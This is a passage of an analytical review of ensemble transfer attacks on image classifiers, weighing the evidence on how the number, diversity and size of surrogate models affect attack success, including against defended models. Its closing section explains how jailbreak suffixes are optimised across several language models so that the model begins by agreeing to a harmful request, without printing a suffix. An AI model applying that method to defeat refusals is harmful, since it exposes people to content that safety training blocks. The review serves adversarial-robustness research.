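The first part matches plain averaging except for its scale. The second part pushes the image towards places where the two gradients agree more. Chen and colleagues use an inequality to link agreement to distance. It can't hold everywhere, because its upper bound becomes negative when all the gradients agree, but it does hold where the gradients sum to zero, which is where plain averaging gets stuck.

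Liu and colleagues recommend both SVRE and CWA against gradient conflict. Their plot of gradient size supports only CWA, because that is the only one of the two it compares with plain momentum. The case for SVRE is also weaker in principle, because every round of SVRE still starts from the average gradient. Although Chen and colleagues designed CWA so that attackers could manage with few surrogates, four of them later used it to make large ensembles work.

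The attack behind the main results combines CWA with a spectrum simulation attack, which computes gradients on copies of the image with randomly altered frequency content. Compared with CWA and momentum alone, this raised ASR on Swin-v2 from 44% to 65% for "car" and from 36% to 62% for "ship". On ConvNeXt the gains were only 6 and 9 points. If doubling the ensemble adds about five points, the better algorithm added as much as four or five doublings on Swin-v2 and one or two on ConvNeXt. The group says that the scaling pattern holds for various attack methods, but α and C depend on the attack as well as the target. Someone using a method that stalls at 30 models could reasonably conclude that more surrogates don't help.

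As the ensemble grew, the perturbations looked more and more like the target object. With all 64 surrogates and a much larger budget of 64/255, the altered photographs showed cat fur, car tyres, deer antlers and bird feathers. This fits the idea that many classifiers share a small, meaningful part of their gradients, which remains when the differences between surrogates cancel. However, this impression comes from selected pictures, and the group did not measure how recognisable the patterns were.

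### Classifiers with defences

The group then used the same surrogates and attack against six defended classifiers. Two used adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. One of these was trained on single-step attacks against itself, and the other was also trained on attacks built on other models. The remaining four defences clean the image before classification. Two are simple operations, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. The third is a denoising network called HGD, trained so that the classifier responds to the cleaned image as it would to the original image before the attack. The fourth, DiffPure, adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

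The attack success rate rose with ensemble size on all six defended models. It rose by more than 20 percentage points on the adversarially trained classifiers, more than 30 on DiffPure and more than 70 on HGD. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding surrogates is enough to break state-of-the-art defences.

That description is too generous to most of these defences. The two forms of adversarial training date from 2016 and 2017, and HGD is about as old. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) attacked similar models with only two surrogates, Inception v3 and Inception v4. Its best attack succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time on three classifiers trained against attacks from other models, and 85.1% on HGD. Studies of this kind usually count any wrong label as a success, so these rates aren't directly comparable with targeted ones. Still, defences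 that two surrogates defeat this often are a poor test of what 64 can do. DiffPure, from 2022, is the most demanding of the six.

An earlier version of the scaling paper found the opposite for adversarially trained targets: adding surrogates did not raise ASR on them at all. The group took this as evidence that the law holds only when surrogates and targets come from the same distribution, as their convergence theorem assumes. They also found that the largest gradients were in completely different parts of an image for ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers.

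The two versions probably tested very different targets. The earlier one cites RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and adversarial defences published in 2024. If its targets came from these sources, the two sets of results are compatible. Attacks made with a large ensemble of ordinary classifiers would transfer to models with old or weak adversarial training, but not to models with strong adversarial training. The later version's claim that the law holds across defences would then be wrong.

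*RobustBlack* (Djilani and Ghamizi, 2024), a separate study of recent robust models, supports this. It tested 13 black-box attacks against eight ImageNet defences. Even the most advanced attacks struggled against simple adversarially trained models, and models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box ones better. Transfer depended heavily on whether the surrogate and the target were similarly robust. This suggests that an attacker facing a robust target would gain more from replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones than from adding more ordinary ones. However, the benchmark covers popular attacks and did not test 64-model ensembles.

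It is less clear how robust such a surrogate should be. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. It then ran nine transfer attacks between defended models and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and its usefulness. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, large enough at the extremes that robustness may matter for some attacks and not others. The finding doesn't contradict Djilani and Ghamizi, because it compares defended surrogates with each other, not with ordinary ones.

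The choice of algorithm also matters against defended models. Chen and colleagues report that CWA beat plain logit averaging by 30% on the strongest defences they tested in 2023, without a large ensemble. Transfer attacks can therefore still fool robust classifiers. The evidence lacks a test of a growing ensemble of robust surrogates against current robust targets, with the algorithm kept fixed.

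### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the 64-surrogate experiment. Yao and colleagues used 54 models to check their theory of ensemble attacks, but they trained those models themselves and did not test for a log-linear law. Two other studies support the weaker claim that success keeps rising beyond four surrogates.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) ran targeted attacks on three classifiers, using 100 images and ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates. Success rose with ensemble size, and 10 surrogates were enough to fool DenseNet-121 98% of the time. However, this attack also queries the target and uses the returned scores to adjust each surrogate's weight. A larger ensemble gives the attacker more weights to adjust, which may help even if the extra models add little to an attack that never contacts the target.

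*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* comes closer to a replication. It compared ensembles of four, six and eight surrogates on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, and every attack it tested did better with more surrogates. But this range covers only one doubling, and three ensemble sizes are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The paper's own attack also took more internal steps as the ensemble grew, so some of its gain may come from extra optimisation.

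Another limitation of all these experiments, and of the 64-surrogate study, is that the surrogates and targets mostly learned from the same images. Chuan Liu's group used ImageNet classifiers as both surrogates and targets. Shared training data probably makes the targets easier to fool and so raises C. It could raise or lower α, because it makes each new surrogate more relevant to the target but also more like the surrogates already in the ensemble.

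One comparison in the four-to-eight experiment separates the number of surrogates from their variety a little better. An attack called CSA uses several saved copies of each model, taken at different points in training. The researchers kept the total at 28 copies and spread them over four, six or eight base models. CSA's success rate rose with each increase in the number of base models. Greater variety could explain this, but so could model size, because the added models included a 101-layer ResNet and a Swin transformer, both much larger than the ResNet-18 and the tiny transformers in the original four.

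## Experiments on diversity: which surrogates to combine

To test diversity on its own, an experiment has to keep the number of surrogates fixed and change only which models are used. Yang and colleagues ran several such tests while developing the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA). SEA also separates two numbers that are usually the same, the number of surrogates the attacker uses at each step and the number used over the whole run.

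### A few surrogates per step, many over the whole run

A conventional ensemble attack uses the same surrogates at every step. SEA instead draws m models at random from a pool of s at each step. It averages their logits, computes one gradient from the result, combines this with the momentum from earlier steps, and changes the image slightly. Each step takes about as much computation as a step with a fixed ensemble of m models, but the whole run can use many more than m.

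Yang and colleagues call the number of distinct models used per step "within-iteration diversity" and the number used over the whole run "cross-iteration diversity". Both measures ignore how similar the models are, so two nearly identical ResNets count as much as a ResNet and a transformer.

The main experiment ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. All 20 models in the pool were convolutional networks, including four ResNets, four VGGs and four DenseNets. The eight targets were two convolutional networks, two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B) and four defended classifiers. The success rates below are for the momentum method.

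| Surrogates at each step | Distinct surrogates over ten steps | Average ASR, eight targets | ASR on ViT-B | ASR on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same four | 4 | 72.6% | 54.7% | 52.0% |
| Four redrawn from 20 | about 18 | 88.4% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| All 20 | 20 | 93.2% | 85.5% | 87.4% |

The figure of 18 is an expected value. The chance that one draw of four misses a given model is 16/20, so the chance that all ten draws miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The expected number of distinct models is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.107), or about 17.9.

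Redrawing the surrogates closed about three-quarters of the gap between using four and using 20, with a fifth of the computation. The gains were largest on the two transformer targets, even though the pool contained no transformers. This was partly because the fixed four already fooled the convolutional targets about 90% of the time, leaving less room for improvement. Still, adding more surrogates of one broad kind clearly helped against another kind, at least when any wrong label counted as a success.

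A smaller test better separates the effect of pool size from that of the number of models used per step. On the four defended classifiers, an attack with three fixed surrogates succeeded 30.8% of the time on average. Adding a fourth model to the pool, but still using only three per step, raised this to 35.1%. Using all four at every step gave 35.2%, so nearly all the benefit of the fourth model came from including it in some of the steps. In a targeted version of the test, redrawing three models from a pool of four at each step, instead of using a fixed three, raised the success rate on adversarially trained classifiers from 22.1% to 33.1%.

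Yang and colleagues also varied how they chose the models. With two surrogates per step from a pool of 20, drawing them independently at each step used about 13 distinct models over ten steps and gave an ASR of 83.5%. Using each model exactly once gave 85.5%. Both versions compute 20 gradients per image, so the two extra points probably came from using seven more distinct models. A third version, which learned which models to favour as it went along, did slightly worse than either, at 83.0%.

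The advantage of redrawing depends on the attack method. It averaged 8.5 points over eight methods, but ranged from 15.8 points with momentum to 3.0 with PGN, which looks for flat regions of the loss by sampling 20 nearby copies of the image at each step. PGN with four fixed surrogates reached 92.9%, almost the same as momentum with all 20. But PGN with four took 194 minutes for the 1,000 images, while momentum with four took about five, so momentum with all 20 would need roughly 27 minutes. Here, adding surrogates achieved almost the same result as using a more elaborate method, in much less time.

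Redrawing the models also helped more than cleverer ways of combining gradients. With four fixed surrogates, SVRE raised the plain ensemble's success rate from 72.6% to 79.8%, and CWA raised it only to 73.2%. Plain averaging over redrawn models reached 88.4%. These were short untargeted attacks with each method's default settings, which may not suit CWA, so the results don't contradict its larger gains elsewhere.

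SEA also outperformed the fixed ensemble on Google's and Baidu's image-recognition services and on two vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). It succeeded on 52 of 100 images against Qwen and 50 against ChatGLM, compared with 40 and 39 for the fixed ensemble. Both gaps favor SEA, but with so few images, either could be due to chance. The criterion was also lenient, because Yang and colleagues asked each model for a one-word label and counted any change as a success, so a change from "bird" to "sparrow" would have counted.

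### Same-family and mixed ensembles

None of these comparisons measures how different the surrogates are. For that, Yang and colleagues use gradient similarity. For the m surrogates at one step, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

D_i = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ cos(g_j, g_k), summed over all pairs j < k

Here g_j is the gradient of surrogate j on the current image. A second quantity, D_c, is the cosine similarity between the average gradients at consecutive steps. Lower values again mean greater diversity, and zero means the gradients are perpendicular.

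In the test that compared three surrogates with four, D_i fell from 0.0062 to 0.0055 and D_c from 0.0023 to 0.0022. Yang and colleagues regard this as consistent with the higher success rates. Both changes are in the right direction, but D_c barely changes. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0026, positive or negative. Averaging over 1,000 images would reduce this noise to about 0.0001, which is as large as the difference between the two values of D_c. D_c was also close to zero when the attack used the same three models at every step, so it is a poor measure of the effect of changing the models.

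Comparing families of models is more informative. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of four models from the same family with a mixed ensemble of one model from each family. One of the families, DPN, is a convolutional design that combines features of ResNet and DenseNet.

| Four surrogates | Reported average ASR, eight targets | Average ASR without VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| All VGG | 65.6% | 55.2% |
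| All ResNet | 73.3% | 65.6% |
| All DPN | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| All DenseNet | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 78.5% | 71.9% |

The reported averages overstate how well two of the ensembles transfer. Two of the eight targets, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, were also surrogates in the VGG and DenseNet ensembles, whose attacks fooled them almost every time. The last column recalculates the averages without these two models.

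On the remaining six targets, the mixed ensemble beat the best single family by two points and the average family by about seven. The gap between the best and worst families was almost 15 points, so choosing a good family mattered more than mixing. But an attacker seldom knows in advance which family will work best, and mixing protects against a bad choice. The mixed ensemble's lead over the DenseNets may also be partly due to model size, because it contained the largest ResNet and the largest DenseNet in the comparison.

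The clearest test of diversity combined three convolutional surrogates (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11) with a different fourth model each time. The last two models in the table, ViT-B and CaiT-S, are transformers, as are the targets DeiT-B and PiT-B.

| Surrogates in the pool | ASR on DPN-131 | ASR on DeiT-B | ASR on PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
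| Plus ResNet-50 | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| Plus DenseNet-201 | 97.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| Plus ViT-B | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| Plus CaiT-S | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Adding CaiT-S raised ASR on DeiT-B by 35 points, while adding ResNet-50 raised it by only five, even though both additions produced a four-model pool. On the convolutional target DPN-131, the pool with CaiT-S did only 1.4 points worse than the one with ResNet-50.

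Adding a transformer may help because its errors are less correlated with those of the other surrogates, so it adds more new information, as in the earlier correlation example. It may also help simply because it resembles the target. This resemblance probably explains much of the result, because CaiT comes from the same research group as DeiT and builds on its training method. The gain was also smaller on PiT-B, which has a less similar design, and almost disappeared on the convolutional target. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to add a surrogate that is unlike both the existing ensemble and the target. That surrogate should also help if diversity is valuable in itself.

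### How the gains change as the pool grows

Yang and colleagues next enlarged the pool from four models to 40, still drawing four per step with the momentum method. The attack success rate rose quickly until the pool reached about 20 models and more slowly after that, which they attribute to saturation.

The slowdown doesn't prove that an attacker runs out of useful models at 20. Ten draws of four reach about 18 distinct models from a pool of 20 and about 26 from a pool of 40, so doubling the pool added only about eight. Moving from four fixed models to a pool of 20 raised ASR by 15.8 points, or about 7.3 points for each doubling of the number of distinct models. Even if a log-linear law held perfectly, the eight extra models would add only about four points. ASR was also close to 90% by then, which left little room for improvement. A longer run with harder targets would be a better test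 of saturation.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, come closer to such a test. Their surrogates were CLIP encoders, which are trained to place images and their captions near each other in one vector space. The attack is also harder because it requires a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. Each step changes the pattern to move the encoders' vectors for the altered images away from those for the originals. The perturbation budget was 12/255.

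The experiments used pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders, with 4, 8 and 16 of them chosen at each step. The pool of 16 had four encoders from each of four groups: ResNets, ConvNeXts, and vision transformers of two sizes. None of the targets was in any pool.

Huang and colleagues define ASR as the share of the target's original performance that the attack removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, ASR is 75%. The classification figures below are averages over nine target encoders. Each encoder classifies an image by finding the nearest caption in a set that names the possible classes. The last column shows the drop in caption quality for BLIP-2, a vision-language model, on MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

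| Encoders in the pool | Encoders per step | Classification, eight datasets | Classification, ImageNet only | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 64.1% |

For classification, the gains slowed between 32 and 64 encoders. Averaged over eight datasets, each of the first four doublings of the pool added about 5.2 points to ASR, the next added 4.4 and the last added 2.0. Some datasets were already near 100% and had little room to improve, but on ImageNet the last doubling added only 0.6 points even though ASR was still below 65%.

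For BLIP-2's captions, by contrast, the largest gain came from the last doubling of the pool. Huang and colleagues tested captioning and question answering on four vision-language models, with two datasets for each task. Between pools of 32 and 64, ASR rose in all eight captioning tests but fell in five of the eight question-answering tests. Transfer therefore doesn't saturate at a single pool size, even for one attack and one set of pools. The 32 extra encoders weren't a random sample, so a different 32 might have given different results.

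The number of encoders used per step grew along with the pool, which could confound the comparison, but this probably matters little. With a pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and the run took 0.3 days on one graphics processor instead of 8.0. This result is stronger than SEA's, perhaps because finding a universal perturbation takes a long run in which every encoder is used many times.

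### Whether the choice rule matters

SEA draws surrogates at random, but X-Transfer uses a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide how often to try each of several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each encoder gets a score, and the attack uses the encoders with the highest scores at each step:

score_i = R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a running average of encoder i's loss, which is high if the current pattern has not yet fooled that encoder. In the second term, n_i is the number of times the attack has chosen encoder i and n is the total number of choices, so the term is large for encoders that the attack has seldom used. The attack therefore concentrates on encoders that are hard to fool but keeps returning to the others in case their losses have changed.

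With a pool of 16 encoders, this bandit rule reached an ASR of 69.2%. A simpler rule that sometimes picks at random and otherwise picks the most resistant encoders reached 69.0%, and purely random choice reached 66.9%. Going from a single encoder to random choice from the pool added 18.5 points and the bandit rule added another 2.3, so almost nine-tenths of the gain came from having the pool. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that favouring resistant encoders is the main reason for X-Transfer's success.

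The rule most often picked vision transformers, including very large ones trained on huge datasets, and the ten models it picked most often covered several training datasets. Huang and colleagues also tested surrogates of one architecture at a time. Patterns built on ResNet encoders transferred poorly to transformers, but patterns built on transformers did transfer to convolutional encoders. If this holds more widely, an attacker who can use only a few surrogates should include a transformer even when the target may be convolutional.

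### When the surrogates don't match the target

An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to decide which surrogates to rely on. The attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) adjusts the weights of 20 surrogates this way. It starts with equal weights and tries the resulting image on the target. If that fails, it picks one surrogate, builds two images, one with that surrogate's weight raised and one with it lowered, and tries both. It keeps the better weights and moves on to another surrogate.

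This method succeeded in over 90% of targeted attacks with about three queries per image on average. It also changed the label on Google's image-recognition service for 91% of images, with an average of 2.9 queries. These results are weaker evidence for choosing surrogates to suit the target than they appear. The first query uses equal weights and each adjustment takes two more, so an average of three queries means about one adjustment. With 20 weights to set, one adjustment can't reveal much about which surrogates resemble the target. Some of the method's success may come from having several attempts.

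An attacker can also use queries to choose a single good surrogate. Maho and Furon (2023), in *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack*, found that a transfer attack with a randomly chosen surrogate can do far worse than an attack that relies on queries alone. They therefore use a few preliminary queries to find the surrogate that best suits the target.

Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) challenge the query-based ensemble methods most directly. In *TransferBench*, they argue that earlier evaluations made these methods look better than they are because researchers tested them with favourable surrogates and weak targets. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the field lacks a standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, which may bias published results.

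*TransferBench* covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 15 attacks and 11 target models. In the homogeneous settings, the surrogates are similar in kind to the target, and in the heterogeneous settings they come from other families. A third group of settings has robust targets. Of the eight published attacks that Brau and colleagues list as subjects, six originally used three or four surrogates, one used ten, and the surrogate ensemble search used 20. The benchmark also includes simple baselines that never adjust an attack in response to the target's outputs.

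Attacks built on homogeneous surrogates transferred well, but success dropped sharply when they crossed from one model family to another. The published methods did worse than the baselines in every group of settings. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the gains reported for these methods come from the similarity between the surrogates and the target, and that the algorithms contribute little.

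Refining the weights with queries never beat a plain average of the surrogates. Keeping the weights fixed and using queries only to check whether an attempt had worked did better than refining them. This supports the suspicion that the 2022 method benefited mainly from repeated attempts. It also agrees with the results from SEA and X-Transfer, where an elaborate rule for choosing surrogates added little or nothing to random choice.

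The drop in success across families doesn't contradict the finding by Yang and colleagues that mixed ensembles transfer better than uniform ones, because the two studies vary different things. A mixed ensemble is more likely to include a surrogate that resembles an unknown target. The heterogeneous settings remove that surrogate, and the remaining variety doesn't make up for it. Both results fit the view that diversity helps mainly by covering more of the kinds of model that the target might be.

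SEA's pool of convolutional networks fooled transformers more than three-quarters of the time, and the reason remains unexplained. SEA had a large perturbation budget (16/255), its attack was untargeted, and it used 20 models, far more than most of the attacks in the benchmark. Any of these could account for the difference, but nobody appears to have varied them one at a time.

Attacking robust targets is a separate problem, which Brau and colleagues describe as still open. Yang and colleagues report success rates between 76% and 97% for SEA on their four defended classifiers, but three of the four use early defences such as HGD. SEA's pool also contained only ordinary classifiers, not the robust surrogates that worked better against newer defences in Djilani and Ghamizi's experiments.

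## One large surrogate or many small ones at equal cost

In most of the experiments described so far, the larger ensemble also took more compute to run. An attacker with a fixed budget has to choose between one surrogate that uses all of it and several smaller ones that share it. The better choice depends partly on what the budget has to cover.

### What equal cost means

A comparison of one large surrogate with many small ones can match compute per step, the number of steps or memory while another of these differs. Yang and colleagues report all the relevant figures for their momentum attack with small ensembles.

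| Surrogates | Average ASR, eight targets | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all used at every step | 40.6% | 4.5 min | 13.3 GB |
| Four, all used at every step | 45.2% | 5.4 min | 18.4 GB |
| Four, three drawn at each step | 45.2% | 4.6 min | 13.3 GB |
| Four, two drawn at each step | 44.4% | 3.1 min | 11.2 GB |

Drawing two of the four models at each step, instead of using all four, lowers ASR by less than a point but saves over 40% of the time and almost 40% of the memory. The number of models run at each step could therefore determine whether the ensemble does better or worse than one large surrogate given the same time and memory.

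Training surrogates can take far more computation than the attack. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020), each independently trained ResNet-50 surrogate made 130 passes, or epochs, through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. That takes about 166 million gradient computations per surrogate, over 600 times the 250,000 needed to attack 5,000 photographs for 50 steps each. An attacker who downloads public models only has to compute the attack.

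### A worked example

Suppose one gradient takes 12 units of compute on a large model and 3 units on each of four small ones. Attacking the large model for 40 steps takes 480 units, and so does attacking all four small models together for 40 steps.

The correlation formula from the theory section allows a rough comparison between one large model and four small ones. If the small models' gradient errors are uncorrelated, the large model is better only if its error variance is less than a quarter of a small model's. With a correlation of 0.5 between the small models, the threshold rises to about 63%. If they are near-copies with a correlation of 0.9, it rises to about 93%, so a slightly lower error variance is enough to make the large model better.

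An attacker with four near-copies could also use only one, at 3 units per step, and run four times as many steps. This helps only if the attack is still improving after 40 steps. If training counts towards the budget, near-copies may still be worthwhile, because a single training run can produce several.

### Many networks from one training run

Gubri and colleagues tested how much such copies, which take little compute to produce, improve transfer attacks. Their argument is Bayesian. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data still doesn't know its weights, because training starts from random values and takes the images in random order. The best adversarial example is therefore one that works on average over all the weights training could plausibly have produced.

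The method, cSGLD, approximates that average with weights saved during one training run. Each of the run's several cycles begins with a high learning rate, which moves the network away from its previous solution. The rate then falls, and near the end of the cycle the method adds a little noise to the training updates and saves the weights several times. On ImageNet, five cycles of 45 epochs produced 15 networks.

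The target was a separately trained ResNet-50, the attack was untargeted, and the perturbation budget was 4/255. Each step used the gradient of only one surrogate, and the next step used a different one, so every attack in the table took 50 gradient computations per image.

| ResNet-50 surrogates | Training epochs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 57.8% |
| Two independent networks | 260 | 74.3% |
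| 15 networks from one cSGLD run | 225 | 90.8% |
| Five independent networks | 650 | 92.8% |
| 15 independent networks | 1,950 | 98.3% |

The independent networks provide an unusually clean test of how the number of surrogates affects success. They share an architecture, a size and a training procedure, differing only through randomness in training, and the attack takes the same amount of computation however many there are. Going from one network to 15 still raised ASR by 40 points, although it probably helped that the target had the same architecture.

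cSGLD is the better choice if training computation is counted. It beat two independent networks by over 16 points with slightly less training. Gubri and colleagues estimate by interpolation that its 15 networks were as effective as 4.3 independent ones, which would have taken 2.5 times as much computation to train. In the worked example, 15 models would match 4.3 independent ones if their correlation were about 0.18.

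The saved networks also helped against other architectures. In this test each surrogate architecture had 135 epochs of training, enough for nine saved networks. Attacks using a single ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 23.4% of the time, and attacks using nine saved ResNet-50s fooled it 61.5% of the time. Four networks of different architectures did no better (61.0%), although they took four times as many training epochs and four gradients per step instead of one. But against EfficientNet-B0, a network designed for mobile phones, the four architectures reached 49.7% and the saved ResNet-50s only 31.1%. The mixed ensemble included another mobile network, MNASNet, so this fits the earlier finding that diversity helps most when it adds a network similar to the target.

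However, saved networks can be too similar to one another. On ImageNet, a method that saved networks from around a single solution was not competitive with methods that saved them from around several. On CIFAR-10, saving more networks stopped helping consistently beyond a certain number, which Gubri and colleagues attribute to correlation between the networks.

Later methods reduced the computation needed for training further by starting from a trained network. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* describes one called LGV, also by Gubri's group, which continues training such a network at a high, constant learning rate and saves its weights along the way. An attacker who downloads the starting network only has to run the extra training.

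### The case for a single CLIP model

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, report strong targeted transfer from a single CLIP model. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses the names of the target's labels but none of its training images. Like X-Transfer, it searches for a universal perturbation. It optimises the perturbation to shift CLIP's vector for an image towards the vector for the attacker's label and away from those for the other labels. During the search, it randomly rotates, rescales and moves each altered image and covers parts of it.

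The comparison below gives average targeted success on seven families of ImageNet classifiers. CGNC trains a network to generate perturbations, FFT adjusts the surrogate's internal features, and CleanSheet uses an ensemble to build a universal pattern.

| Attack | Surrogate | ASR at 32/255 | ASR at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivIntruder | One CLIP model | 69.7% | 30.4% |
| CGNC | One ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 28.5% |
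| FFT | One ResNet-50 | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| CleanSheet | Ensemble of light convolutional networks | 52.9% | 10.7% |
| CGNC | One CLIP model | 28.2% | 3.8% |

UnivIntruder beat the ensemble by 17 points at the larger budget and by 20 at the smaller one. But two attacks on a single ResNet-50 also beat the ensemble, so the result reflects the attack method at least as much as the surrogates. CLIP led the best ResNet-50 attack by only two or three points, but did so without access to the training images that the ResNet-50 shared with the targets. All these figures are for one target label, "hen". Across five labels, UnivIntruder's average success at 32/255 ranged from 23.0% for "labrador retriever" to 69.7%.

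Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the random transformations, success on ResNet targets fell from 77.6% to 2.4%. Without the vectors for the other labels, it fell to 20.4%. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP or ImageBind, two other models that relate images to text, mattered less, with success averaging 51.5% and 65.0% respectively over the seven families. ImageBind's image encoder has about seven times as many parameters as the CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain the result either.

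This CLIP model's image encoder, a vision transformer with coarse patches, needs about as much computation per image as a ResNet-50, so by that measure the model isn't a particularly large surrogate. Its training set is large, with about two billion captioned images. If training is counted, the model required by far the most computation of any surrogate in the comparison, but an attacker can download it without repeating that training. The universal pattern further complicates the comparison because finding one took 320,000 image gradients, as many as 50-step attacks on 6,400 separate photographs, but the attacker can then add it to any number of images.

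Xu and colleagues did not run UnivIntruder on several CLIP models. The X-Transfer experiments come closest, although their attack was untargeted. A pool of 16 CLIP encoders did far better in those experiments than a single encoder, even when each step used only one encoder from the pool. So a strong single surrogate can beat an ensemble of weaker ones, and adding more surrogates can still improve the attack with little or no extra compute per step.

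### What happens when only size changes

Yao and colleagues provide evidence that small surrogates transfer well. They attacked a ResNet-18 using up to 18 very small networks, each with one to three hidden or convolutional layers before the final classification layer, and success rose with the number of networks on all three datasets. But they didn't include a large surrogate, so their experiment can't show whether 18 small networks are better than one large one. The same limitation applies to jailbreaks built on language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and tried on much larger ones.

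Small surrogates don't always transfer well. In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet tests, adversarial examples made on a single MNASNet, with about 4 million parameters, fooled the three larger networks only 5% to 8% of the time. Examples made on EfficientNet-B0, which is only slightly larger, fooled them 14% to 17% of the time. DenseNet-121 has about a third as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its examples fooled both mobile networks slightly more often.

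The same paper incidentally tests the second claim. Its CIFAR-10 surrogates were two kinds of residual network: PreResNet-110, which is deep and narrow with under 2 million parameters, and a WideResNet with about 36 million. The attack again used one surrogate's gradient per step.

| Surrogates | ASR on VGG-16 | ASR on VGG-19 | ASR on WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PreResNet-110 | 22.3% | 21.0% | 47.6% |
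| One WideResNet | 20.2% | 18.5% | 60.8% |
| Four PreResNet-110s | 38.2% | 35.6% | 72.6% |
| Four WideResNets | 36.3% | 33.6% | 83.2% |

Four small surrogates beat one large WideResNet against all three targets, including another WideResNet. Together, the four have less than a quarter of the large network's parameters, and each attack step takes less than a tenth of the compute. When the number of surrogates was the same, whether one or four, the larger architecture did slightly worse than the smaller one against the VGGs and better only against the WideResNet.

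This comparison has serious weaknesses as a test of size. The two architectures differ in shape as well as in number of parameters, and the extra parameters did not produce a better classifier. The WideResNet used as a target was slightly less accurate than the PreResNet-110 trained in the same way (92.1% versus 93.3%), so a well-tuned large network might be a better surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences in transfer between surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights, using 10,000 adversarial examples from each and 100 target models. A fair test of one large surrogate would therefore repeat the training several times.

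Other studies also suggest that size is a poor guide to transfer success. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services, reports that success does not rise steadily with a surrogate's depth and parameter count. A network of suitable depth can outperform both simpler and deeper ones. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that two other properties tracked ASR much better than the remaining factors it examined: the surrogate's smoothness, meaning how little its gradient changes when the image changes slightly, and how closely its gradient agrees with the target's. A larger model could have more or less of either, depending on its training.

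Training a surrogate for less time can improve transfer. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks using surrogates taken from partway through training transferred better than earlier attack methods using ordinary surrogates. A fully trained network is therefore not necessarily the strongest single surrogate, so some published comparisons may overstate the advantage of ensembles over a well-chosen single model.

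No published experiment appears to have been designed to compare one large surrogate with several small ones at equal total compute. Such an experiment could use one family of models in several sizes, all trained on the same data, and compare one large model with two medium ones and four small ones. It would also need targets from outside the family, since the WideResNet results show how much a shared architecture can inflate a large surrogate's success rate.

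## Jailbreak prompts optimised on several language models

Attackers can use the ensemble method on text as well as images. The target is then a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker wants a jailbreak, an input that makes it comply anyway. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, generated jailbreaks automatically on small open models and found that many also worked on commercial chatbots. Their best success rates are high, but little of that success can be credited to the number of surrogates.

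### From pixels to tokens

The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of text that often looks like nonsense. The search doesn't try to produce a complete harmful answer. It only tries to make the model begin by agreeing, because a model that has started to comply usually carries on. Zou and colleagues add up this loss over several models and many requests:

minimise over s: Σᵢ Σⱼ −log Pᵢ(aⱼ | rⱼ, s)

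Here s is the suffix, rⱼ is the j-th request and aⱼ is an agreeing opening for it. Pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i assigns to that opening given the request and the suffix. The sum over i runs over the surrogate ensemble, as in the image attacks. The sum over j is meant to make the suffix universal, so that it also works on requests outside the set, much as X-Transfer's single pattern works on many images. The formula has no perturbation budget, because a reader can see any added text.

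Text is harder to optimise than an image. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but can change a token only by replacing it with another, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a replacement. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has about 320,000 possible single replacements, too many to try at every step. Zou and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then compute the actual loss for a random sample from the shortlist and keep the replacement with the lowest loss.

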